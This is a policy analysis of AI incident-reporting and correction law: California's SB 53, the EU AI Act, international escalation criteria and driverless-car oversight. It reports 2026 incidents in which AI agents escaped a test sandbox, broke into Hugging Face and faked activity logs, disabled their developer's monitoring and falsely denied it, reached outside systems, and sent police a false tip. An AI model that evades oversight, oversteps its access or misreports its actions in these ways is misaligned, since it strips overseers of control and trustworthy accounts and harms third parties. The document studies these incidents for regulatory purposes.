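SB 53 doesn't require anyone to restrict, repair or withdraw a model after a report. Cal OES must review what developers send and may pass it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

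The law offers one indirect route to a correction. A large developer's framework must describe how it responds to critical safety incidents, and the developer can be liable for breaking that framework. If a company promised in its framework to suspend a model after a particular kind of incident and then didn't, the state could seek a penalty, though the company decides what to promise.

Outsiders also can't easily check whether anyone has filed a report, because California's public records law doesn't apply to these reports. Cal OES must publish anonymised summaries, but only from 1 January 2027.

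### What counts as a critical safety incident

The definition has four clauses, and an event needs to meet only one of them:

- Weights. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- Catastrophe. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
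- Deception. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

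The deception clause is therefore the only one that can apply before anyone is harmed. This weakens the 24-hour rule, which covers imminent danger only if the event already counts as a critical safety incident. If a developer loses control of a model that is about to injure someone, SB 53 sets no reporting deadline until the injury happens, unless the model has also used the kind of deception the clause describes.

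SB 53's whistleblower provisions define "critical safety incident" slightly more broadly than its reporting rules do, also counting stolen weights that lead to property damage. An incident can therefore be critical under the whistleblower provisions even though the company has no duty to report it.

Newspaper readers could easily have expected a broader reporting requirement. When Newsom signed the bill, the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) gave "cyberattacks or unsafe behavior by autonomous AI systems" as examples of what companies would have to report.

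### The break-ins

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack, a group of agents left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were apparently looking for the test's answers. International Business Times' *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed connected with such tests.

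Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research later investigated with OpenAI's permission. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, they found that about 700 agents joined the attack and that agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

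A month before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

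Anthropic began disclosing similar cases on 30 July. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. By 9 September, the company had disclosed four incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been working on cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had been reckless and had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

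On 9 October, Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In one case from July, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site, where the spam filter caught it.

### How the incidents fit the definition

No deaths or injuries are known in any of these cases, and the known damage is far below $1 billion. Only the deception clause might apply. The table includes another OpenAI case, from October, because it comes closest to what that clause describes.

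| Incident | Weights | Catastrophe | Loss of control | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face | Fails, no injury | Fails, harm too small | Fails, no injury | Unclear, but arguable |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | Fails, no injury | Fails, harm too small | Fails, no injury | Unclear, little public evidence |
| Claude models enter outside systems in four incidents | Fails, no injury | Fails, harm too small | Fails, no injury | Probably fails, Anthropic found no attempt at concealment |
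| Claude sends police a false tip | Fails, no injury | Fails, harm too small | Fails, no injury | Fails, the false statement was aimed at the police and not at Anthropic |
| OpenAI agents weaken the company's monitoring | Fails, no injury | Fails, harm too small | Fails, no injury | Unclear, the closest match |

Arnold and Llerena (2026) analysed the Hugging Face case soon after it became public, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the case might meet some parts of the deception clause but doubted that it met all of them.

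Arnold and Llerena noted in July that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had simply used every available means to solve the task. The METR and Redwood findings in late August changed this. If OpenAI relied on the faked logs to monitor its agents, the agents deceived their developer in a way that undermined its monitoring.

Commentators disagree about the exception for evaluations. KQED reads the law as expressly excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, and the wording supports them. The exception covers an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception aimed at the developer's controls, whereas OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking on an assigned task.

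The remaining requirement is an increase in catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to satisfy because this incident was so far from mass injury or enormous damage. However, the statute's list of catastrophic conduct includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evading a developer's control, and the agents did both at once. SB 53 gives no baseline for measuring an increase in risk, so OpenAI could defend its decision not to report, though a cautious lawyer could advise reporting.

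The state took the second view. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, before METR and Redwood published their findings, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Cal OES also told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair description of the law, but it doesn't settle whether faked logs bring this incident within the deception clause.

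Mission Local concludes that SB 53 also didn't cover the early Anthropic cases, similar ones at Meta, or a May incident in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website. According to KQED, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities about Hugging Face, but that doesn't mean it filed a report under SB 53. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

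SB 53 might not have required a report of the false police tip even if the tip had led to someone's injury. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Anthropic may have trained it with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If so, it isn't a "frontier model", and the law would only have encouraged a report.

In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the agents had taken routine instructions as permission, and that one then falsely denied what it had done. This happened during internal work, so the exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply, but the statute covers deception used to get round the controls, and a lie told afterwards may not count. OpenAI also said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, which would make it hard to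 prove an increase in catastrophic risk. If the deception clause doesn't cover a case like this, it is hard to think of an ordinary incident that it would cover.

### Detection was often the slowest step

SB 53's deadlines run from the day a developer discovers an incident. In several of these cases, most of the delay came before that.

| Incident | Detection | Notification | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
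| Hugging Face, 9–13 July | Hugging Face noticed first. OpenAI made the connection days later | Hugging Face went public on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and tightened isolation |
| Medicare portal, June | No public date | The Australian government learned of it in September | No separate change documented |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | After OpenAI's disclosure, in at least some cases | Public disclosures from 30 July to 9 September | No date documented for a specific change |
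| False police tip, July | 28 September | Police on 7 October, the public on 9 October | Anthropic announced by 9 October that it had suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations |
| OpenAI research agent contacts an outside chatbot, 20 September | Within minutes, according to California | No separate notice documented | Staff stopped the run two hours later, and OpenAI paused some training |

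The dates for the police tip come from AI Central's *Profitable Panic*, an opinion blog that argues the press exaggerated these incidents. It puts the delay in the Medicare case at 84 days. A 15-day rule that covered the breach would have brought the news forward by many weeks if OpenAI knew about it for most of that time, but would have made little difference if OpenAI found it only in September.

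In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI went public eight days after the last recorded action, sooner than SB 53 would have required a report. But it had less choice about disclosure because the victim had already announced the attack. OpenAI had acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local, but it limited the outside investigators to events between 26 June and 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. So there is no independent account of whether OpenAI could have prevented the attack by acting on the earlier signs.

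With the false tip, Anthropic took about two months or more to find out what its model had done, then nine days to tell the police. A shorter legal deadline would have affected only the nine days. Anthropic's report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes the impact as minimal, but the company still cut all its internal evaluations off from the live internet. SB 53 did not require this broad correction, which came ten weeks after Anthropic first disclosed that a test had reached real systems, although the company may have taken narrower steps in the meantime.

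These changes affected how the companies trained and tested their models, but customers kept their access. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack, was running in ChatGPT by August. Keeping it available is defensible, since OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test that customers' versions still had. Still, the largest known break-in by AI agents led to no documented withdrawal of a public model.

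### Should near misses count?

Researchers often use a wider definition of an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as well as events that caused harm, in line with safety literature in other fields. The paper acknowledges that there was no agreed definition for AI and that its own might not work as a legal rule.

Arnold and Llerena argue that California's definition defeats the purpose of reporting. Officials need reports to work out whether an event involved deception or a greater risk of catastrophe, but SB 53 requires a company to report only after it has reached that conclusion itself. The government would also hardly need a report to learn that a model had contributed to more than 50 deaths. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events that are unexpected, show advanced ability in areas such as biology and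 hacking, or expose a failure of safety or security. They would also include model theft and loss of control, even where no one is hurt.

Opponents of a low threshold argue that it would overwhelm the state with reports and waste developers' time. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, objected in 2025 that even SB 53 made companies spend resources on "hypothetical risks" instead of demonstrable harms, the Los Angeles Times reported. Unauthorised attacks by AI agents have since occurred, which weakens that objection. The practical worry is still reasonable, because a small team at Cal OES could miss an important report among hundreds of unimportant ones.

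The number of reports would depend on where the state sets the reporting threshold. OpenAI has told California that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Even if all of these incidents happened between 1 January and 16 November 2026, that is a little under two a week. Five developers with similar records would produce about nine reports a week, which Cal OES could read. But a rule covering every serious act of misbehaviour inside a company could produce far more. If a monitor flagged tasks at the rate it flagged GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, a million tasks would produce more than 600 reports.

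California could therefore require a prompt report when an agent enters an outside system without permission or disables its developer's controls, and ask for periodic totals of everything else. Arnold and Llerena propose a similar system, in which companies would send a brief notice first if a full report would hinder containment of the incident, and could submit less urgent information in regular, anonymised batches. SB 53 already provides a channel for such submissions, since large developers send Cal OES summaries of their internal risk assessments. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, treats sorting incident information as one of the main choices California has to make in implementing the law.

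A more difficult objection is that reporting gives developers an incentive not to search their records carefully, because those that do will find and report more incidents and look worse than competitors that don't. At the time of the Hugging Face disclosure, KQED noted that several other developers had revealed no such events, which didn't mean that none had happened. Anonymised reports would help a little, but a duty to monitor would help more because careless companies would also have to search.

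SB 53 leaves another gap because its definition of a critical safety incident covers only frontier models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent reporting that also covers open models and the agents people build with them. It cites a University of Toronto experiment in which freely available models powered a self-spreading computer worm. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents under SB 53, but Cal OES doesn't have to review their reports.

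According to Arnold and Llerena, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, so both laws have the same weakness. All three states rely mainly on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach as the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument for choosing transparency over detailed safety rules, but it does little to justify a definition that left companies free not to tell the states about the year's most informative failures.

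### OpenAI's change of mind and California's lawsuit

OpenAI called for a stronger SB 53 on 21 August, a month after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The company had once opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI now wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. It also asked for stronger protections to stop models getting past a developer's own security.

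This would be a useful change because it would cover tests before launch and, with the word "could", near misses. The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents would both fit. The false police tip would not, because Claude doesn't seem to have bypassed any security or exposed anything confidential. However, the passage Engadget quotes calls for monitoring without calling for companies to be required to report what they find.

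OpenAI had other reasons to support a stricter law. An expert told Fortune (2026) that it could hinder competitors and help OpenAI keep its lead. It could also show regulators and investors that the company took safety seriously after the hack. Both points may be true, but they are little evidence of whether the amendment is good. Whatever OpenAI's motives, monitoring would have addressed the slowest part of several of these cases.

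California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation, served OpenAI with a subpoena in October and sued the company under older laws on 16 November. According to International Business Times' *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the case rests on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community.

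OpenAI told Bonta's office about more than 80 losses of control. According to the complaint, it had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit. The larger figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks, but the difference shows how much the public didn't know. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of stonewalling the investigation. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. In a statement to the Associated Press, it pointed to its published technical reports and stronger safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

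No court has ruled on the allegations. Bonta is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, though courts can count violations in other ways. The requested injunction matters more because it could force OpenAI to change how it tests its models. SB 53 gives Cal OES no clear power to require such changes.

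### The September order and the proposed shutdown power

On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law within two months. The order also sped up two new laws on outside verifiers and auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026), the agencies had to consider a kill switch and a definition of critical safety incidents that includes losses of control "such as the Hugging Face attack".

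CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* points out that some of this revived SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He wrote the bill and was running for Congress at the time, so his opinion isn't neutral. Still, annual audits might have given someone outside OpenAI a reason to ask about its test environment before July.

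Newsom published the recommendations on 18 November in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would widen incident reporting and let the state limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut a model down in an emergency, and the state could order a shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system.

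According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or of a serious risk that humans would lose control, to issue an emergency order. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court and ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. Cal OES would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

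These are better conditions than Anthropic had when the federal government forced it to withdraw Fable 5 in June. A court could test the evidence. If the government had been required to use the least restrictive measure, customers might also not have lost the whole model over one known bypass.

The shutdown power would have done little during the Hugging Face attack. The agents were inside the company's systems for about two and a half days, and Hugging Face had removed them before OpenAI knew it was responsible. Even with a 48-hour deadline, the first report to the state would have arrived after the attack ended. According to California's complaint, in the September case OpenAI's staff took two hours to stop a run that its monitors had flagged within minutes. An automatic stop would have helped more in that case than any government order.

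A state order would be better suited to a danger that lasts for days or weeks, such as a company restarting training before it has fixed the fault. Officials could issue one only if they knew about the danger, so the power depends heavily on the wider reporting rules proposed with it. An order would also work only on models that somebody still controls, which excludes copies of open weights.

The recommendations aren't binding, and California cannot issue such an order until the legislature passes a law. Legislators return on 7 December. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has said he will move quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law".

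## The European Union's duty to report and correct

The European Union already has the kind of shutdown power that California is considering. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires companies to report serious incidents and correct faulty systems, and lets public authorities order systems withdrawn. But in July 2026 the EU postponed most of these duties for high-risk systems, days before many of them were due to apply. It kept the rules for the most capable general-purpose models on schedule, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce them since 2 August.

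A high-risk AI system either has a sensitive purpose listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring or policing, or serves as a safety component in a regulated product such as a lift. National market surveillance authorities, which also deal with dangerous toys and machines, supervise most of these systems. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Under the Act, a "provider" develops a system or sells it under its own name, and a "deployer" is an organisation that uses it.

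### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of these outcomes:

- someone's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

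A single serious injury is enough to trigger the EU's duty to report, whereas the catastrophe clause in California's SB 53 starts at more than 50 people. Near misses don't count, and the duty usually begins after the harm, although the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* describes incident reporting as an early warning system.

Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened, immediately and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died. It is 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a serious incident that breaches EU law and harms people's collective interests in several countries. A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete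 report first.

### From a report to a correction

Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct this by bringing the system into line, disabling it, withdrawing it or recalling it. The Act uses "withdraw" narrowly, to mean stopping further supply. A recall takes the system back from deployers who already have it, or disables it.

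Under Article 79, an authority must evaluate an AI system if it has sufficient reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If it finds a breach of the Act, it orders the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the provider doesn't comply, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country, and other EU countries must follow unless one of them or the Commission objects.

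The weakness of Article 20 is that it depends on a breach of the requirements, which harm alone doesn't prove. Suppose a provider declares that its system misses 3% of tumours, and it does miss 3% in use. A patient whose tumour it missed may die, but the provider can argue that the system works as declared and needs no correction. Article 82 partly addresses this by letting an authority demand measures for a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous.

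### A wrong scan, day by day

In one example from the Commission's draft, an AI system analyses a medical image incorrectly. A doctor relies on the analysis to make a diagnosis or choose a treatment, and the patient is harmed.

Even though the doctor's decision comes between the software's analysis and the injury, the Commission counts the software as a cause if the harm would probably not have happened without the wrong analysis. This rule matters because many high-risk systems only advise people. If a human decision broke the causal chain, a provider could escape the reporting duty by having a person approve every output.

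The Commission excludes harm that results from users' unexpected errors. Harm caused by a doctor ignoring a correct warning from the software would probably fall outside the definition. But a provider would struggle to argue that trusting the software too readily is unexpected, because Article 14 of the Act mentions that tendency.

Suppose the patient needs hospital treatment as a result, which the Commission lists as serious harm. Counting from the day the hospital recognises the incident, the latest dates are:

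| By | Who | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Hospital | Tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authority. The Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours |
| From day 1 | Provider | Investigate without delay, assess the risk and begin correcting the fault |
| Day 16 | Provider | Report to the authority (day 11 if the patient has died) |
| Day 23 | Authority | Take appropriate measures, within seven days of the report (day 18 if the patient has died) |

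If the authority then allowed the full 15 working days under Article 79, the correction could arrive about 44 days after the hospital noticed the problem. But Article 20 requires a provider that already knows its system breaks the rules to act immediately.

The provider must also preserve the evidence. It has to inform the authority before changing the system in a way that could affect a later investigation, for instance by updating the software or editing logs. It doesn't need permission, so the rule should not delay an urgent rollback by much.

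However, the example fits the Act's reporting rules badly. Software that reads scans is normally a medical device, and Article 73(10) limits AI Act reports on such devices to breaches of fundamental rights. The Commission acknowledges this limit elsewhere in the same draft. The provider would instead report the injury under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which sets similar deadlines. That older law already applies, and it protects patients better, at least for near misses, because it also covers incidents that might have led to death or serious harm. The timetable above is more relevant to high-risk systems without an equivalent reporting law.

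### Which duties apply in December 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules because, according to its preamble, delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national supervision had made compliance harder than expected. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates.

| Provision | Position in December 2026 |
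|---|---|
| Article 20, provider corrects a high-risk system | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices |
| Article 73, provider reports a serious incident | Formally applies, but has no high-risk systems to apply to yet |
| Article 79, authority orders a correction | Applies, but most of the requirements it would enforce do not |
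| Article 55, developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk reports a serious incident | Applies |
| Article 93, Commission restricts, withdraws or recalls a general-purpose model | Applies since 2 August 2026 |

Article 73 takes effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. But Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* explains that the EU has postponed Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk.

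The final guidance on reporting serious incidents is also late. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), the notice that accompanied the draft in September 2025, invited comments until 7 November. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* expected a final version to apply from August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December, though providers of high-risk systems now have another year before they need it.

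Some systems may never come under the high-risk rules. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, systems already in service before the new dates are covered only if their design changes significantly, though there is some uncertainty about public authorities. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, told Soares (2026, *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*) that a hiring system launched before December 2027 could stay outside the Act indefinitely. This gives companies a reason to launch early. It may also discourage them from correcting faulty systems, since a thorough redesign could bring a system under the Act.

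### Deadlines and recalls for general-purpose models

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", but the Act doesn't specify a number of days.

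The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. Developers can sign this voluntary code and use it to demonstrate that they comply with the Act, as OpenAI did in 2025. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the deadlines for a first report:

| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
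| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The five-day category is the most useful addition, because someone can steal a model's weights long before anyone uses them to cause harm. Under the Code, a developer need not report a near miss, but a near miss can oblige it to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*).

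Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to meet its obligations, or to reduce a systemic risk when an official evaluation has raised serious concern. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, explains that the Commission normally begins with a "structured dialogue", in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

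This procedure would have given Anthropic much more opportunity to propose a narrower correction than it had in June, when the US government forced it to withdraw Fable 5. But it could leave a dangerous model in use while the two sides talk, and an incident report doesn't oblige the Commission to start the procedure. A recall also wouldn't reach copies of open weights that people had already downloaded.

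### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security and the monitoring of models in use. Another, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies.

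On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen. A month later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) says, citing the Euronews report, that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily but the AI Office found them insufficient.

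As of early December, no fine, restriction or recall of a general-purpose model under the Act is publicly known. The documented effect so far is that companies have had to answer questions. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, though, and the threat of these penalties may have influenced companies in private.

The investigation may also fail on a point of law. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers cited by Constantin argue that this exemption covers the tests. The argument is weaker for any model that was already on sale at the time. The same article excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but the Act defines that as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, which does not obviously describe agents that escaped.

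Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the break-ins before disclosing them publicly, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed a formal report on the Hugging Face attack but none on RubyGems, a software registry that independent researchers say its agents targeted in May. OpenAI replied that the agents had performed harmless tasks there and that it couldn't confirm any attempt to exploit security flaws.

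Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported a third case, in which its agents took over a German-language wiki in May. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that Regnier said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. Hennis and Cornelißen take this to mean a report on the wiki, but Euractiv writes that OpenAI never reported that incident. Regnier may have been referring to the Hugging Face report.

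Hennis doubts that the wiki case met the legal definition, since nobody died, infrastructure kept running and no serious property damage was apparent. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

### Vague terms and overlapping duties

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) criticise several of the Act's terms as impractical. Before a developer can spot a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, someone has to list those obligations and work out what a breach of each would look like in the developer's data. "Serious harm" to health also needs a threshold developers can measure. Their suggested model is the EU's rules for digital failures in finance, which use figures such as 100,000 affected clients or 24 hours of disruption.

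The Commission's draft lists types of serious health harm, including hospitalisation and lasting impairment. For fundamental rights, it would require reports only of breaches that interfere significantly with rights "on a large scale", such as a hiring system that excludes applicants by ethnicity. This limit would spare authorities many minor complaints, but the words "on a large scale" don't appear in Article 3(49), and a single wrongful arrest could be serious enough to warrant a report.

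The test for property is less successful, because a percentage is a poor measure of how much an incident matters to the public. The Commission suggests that damage should make the property unusable for its purpose and exceed 5% of its purchase price. Destroying a €400 phone would meet both conditions, while €2 million of damage to a €50 million factory would fail the second. The Commission would also consider other factors, such as effects on people's livelihoods.

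Companies also face overlapping reporting duties. The operator of an electricity network may already have to send a cybersecurity authority a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within about a month. The Commission says that where another EU law has equivalent reporting rules, the AI Act requires additional reports only for breaches of fundamental rights. The operator would therefore report a blackout caused by an AI system under the other law, but if the system systematically cut off low-income districts first, it would have to report the discrimination under the AI Act.

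This avoids some duplicate paperwork, but it also means that the Act's two-day deadline for critical infrastructure will rarely apply. For other overlaps, including personal data breaches and faults in machinery, lifts and toys, the Commission wrote only that it would explain the relationship "at a later point". The July 2026 amendments partly remedy this by letting the Commission limit AI Act duties for products whose own safety laws protect people equally well.

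### When to escalate an incident internationally

Gomez and colleagues also propose criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs a response from more than one country. Officials would work through eight criteria in order:

1. Did AI contribute to the incident?
2. Does an existing exclusion apply, for example for military use?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone take its weights, or did its developer lose control of it?
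4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones, so that officials should assess them together?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and was it severe or catastrophic?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Could permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

Any event under the third criterion triggers immediate escalation, even if no harm is confirmed. The researchers take this idea from the World Health Organization, whose members must report diseases such as smallpox without waiting for cases to rise. An incident also escalates if the harm is severe and crosses borders. Near misses that reveal a wider danger lead to an "alert", which means sharing information or offering support, and officials discard the rest.

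The researchers tried the criteria on ten cases. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. A state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code was a clear case for escalation. The criteria worked less well for harm spread thinly over many people. xAI's Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak, but each image scored only 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale. Even considered together, the images didn't reach Level 4 in any category by the scale's numerical descriptions. The researchers escalated the case anyway, so the result depended on judgement as well as the written thresholds.

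The test was also small, and the researchers were assessing their own framework. But the third criterion is much clearer than the EU's definition of a serious incident. Officials applying this criterion to the Hugging Face attack could have escalated the case because OpenAI had lost control of its agents, without first deciding whether the damage was serious enough.

The researchers admit that the criteria are poorly suited to continuous harm. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. If that alone triggered escalation, developers would be escalating constantly. The researchers suggest agreeing on common definitions and a normal rate, then requiring a report when the rate rises abnormally, much as banks monitor fraud losses. Developers would have to measure the harm continuously and share the results. Regulators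 would also need to consider the starting rate acceptable, because a high but steady rate would never trigger a report.

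## Driverless cars: permits, crash reports and recalls

The EU's power to recall AI models is new, but American regulators have been correcting driverless cars for years. California decides which companies may run them and on which roads. Federal rules require the companies to report crashes and recall software with a safety defect. California suspended the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023, and its driverless service never resumed. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has filed eight recalls since February 2024. After at least two of those recalls, its cars repeated the behaviour the recall was supposed to fix.

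### California's three permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves driverless cars in three stages. A company tests its cars with a safety driver, then without one, and finally applies to deploy them to the public. The DMV rewrote its rules on 28 April 2026. According to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must now complete 50,000 test miles in each of the first two stages, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, which California previously barred.

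The company also submits a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its hardware, software and operations are safe. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt Title 13, Division 1, Chapter 1, Article 3.8*, the department approves the application if it concludes from the testing that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of death or injury. The permit covers particular vehicle models, areas, types of road and operating hours. To add to these, or to raise the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour, the company must apply again with an updated safety case and, for ordinary cars, at least 25,000 test miles.

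A second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), oversees passenger service. In August 2026 Waymo wanted to serve a larger area and use a new vehicle, the Ojai. The DMV had approved both, and the CPUC then approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan (CPUC, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026).

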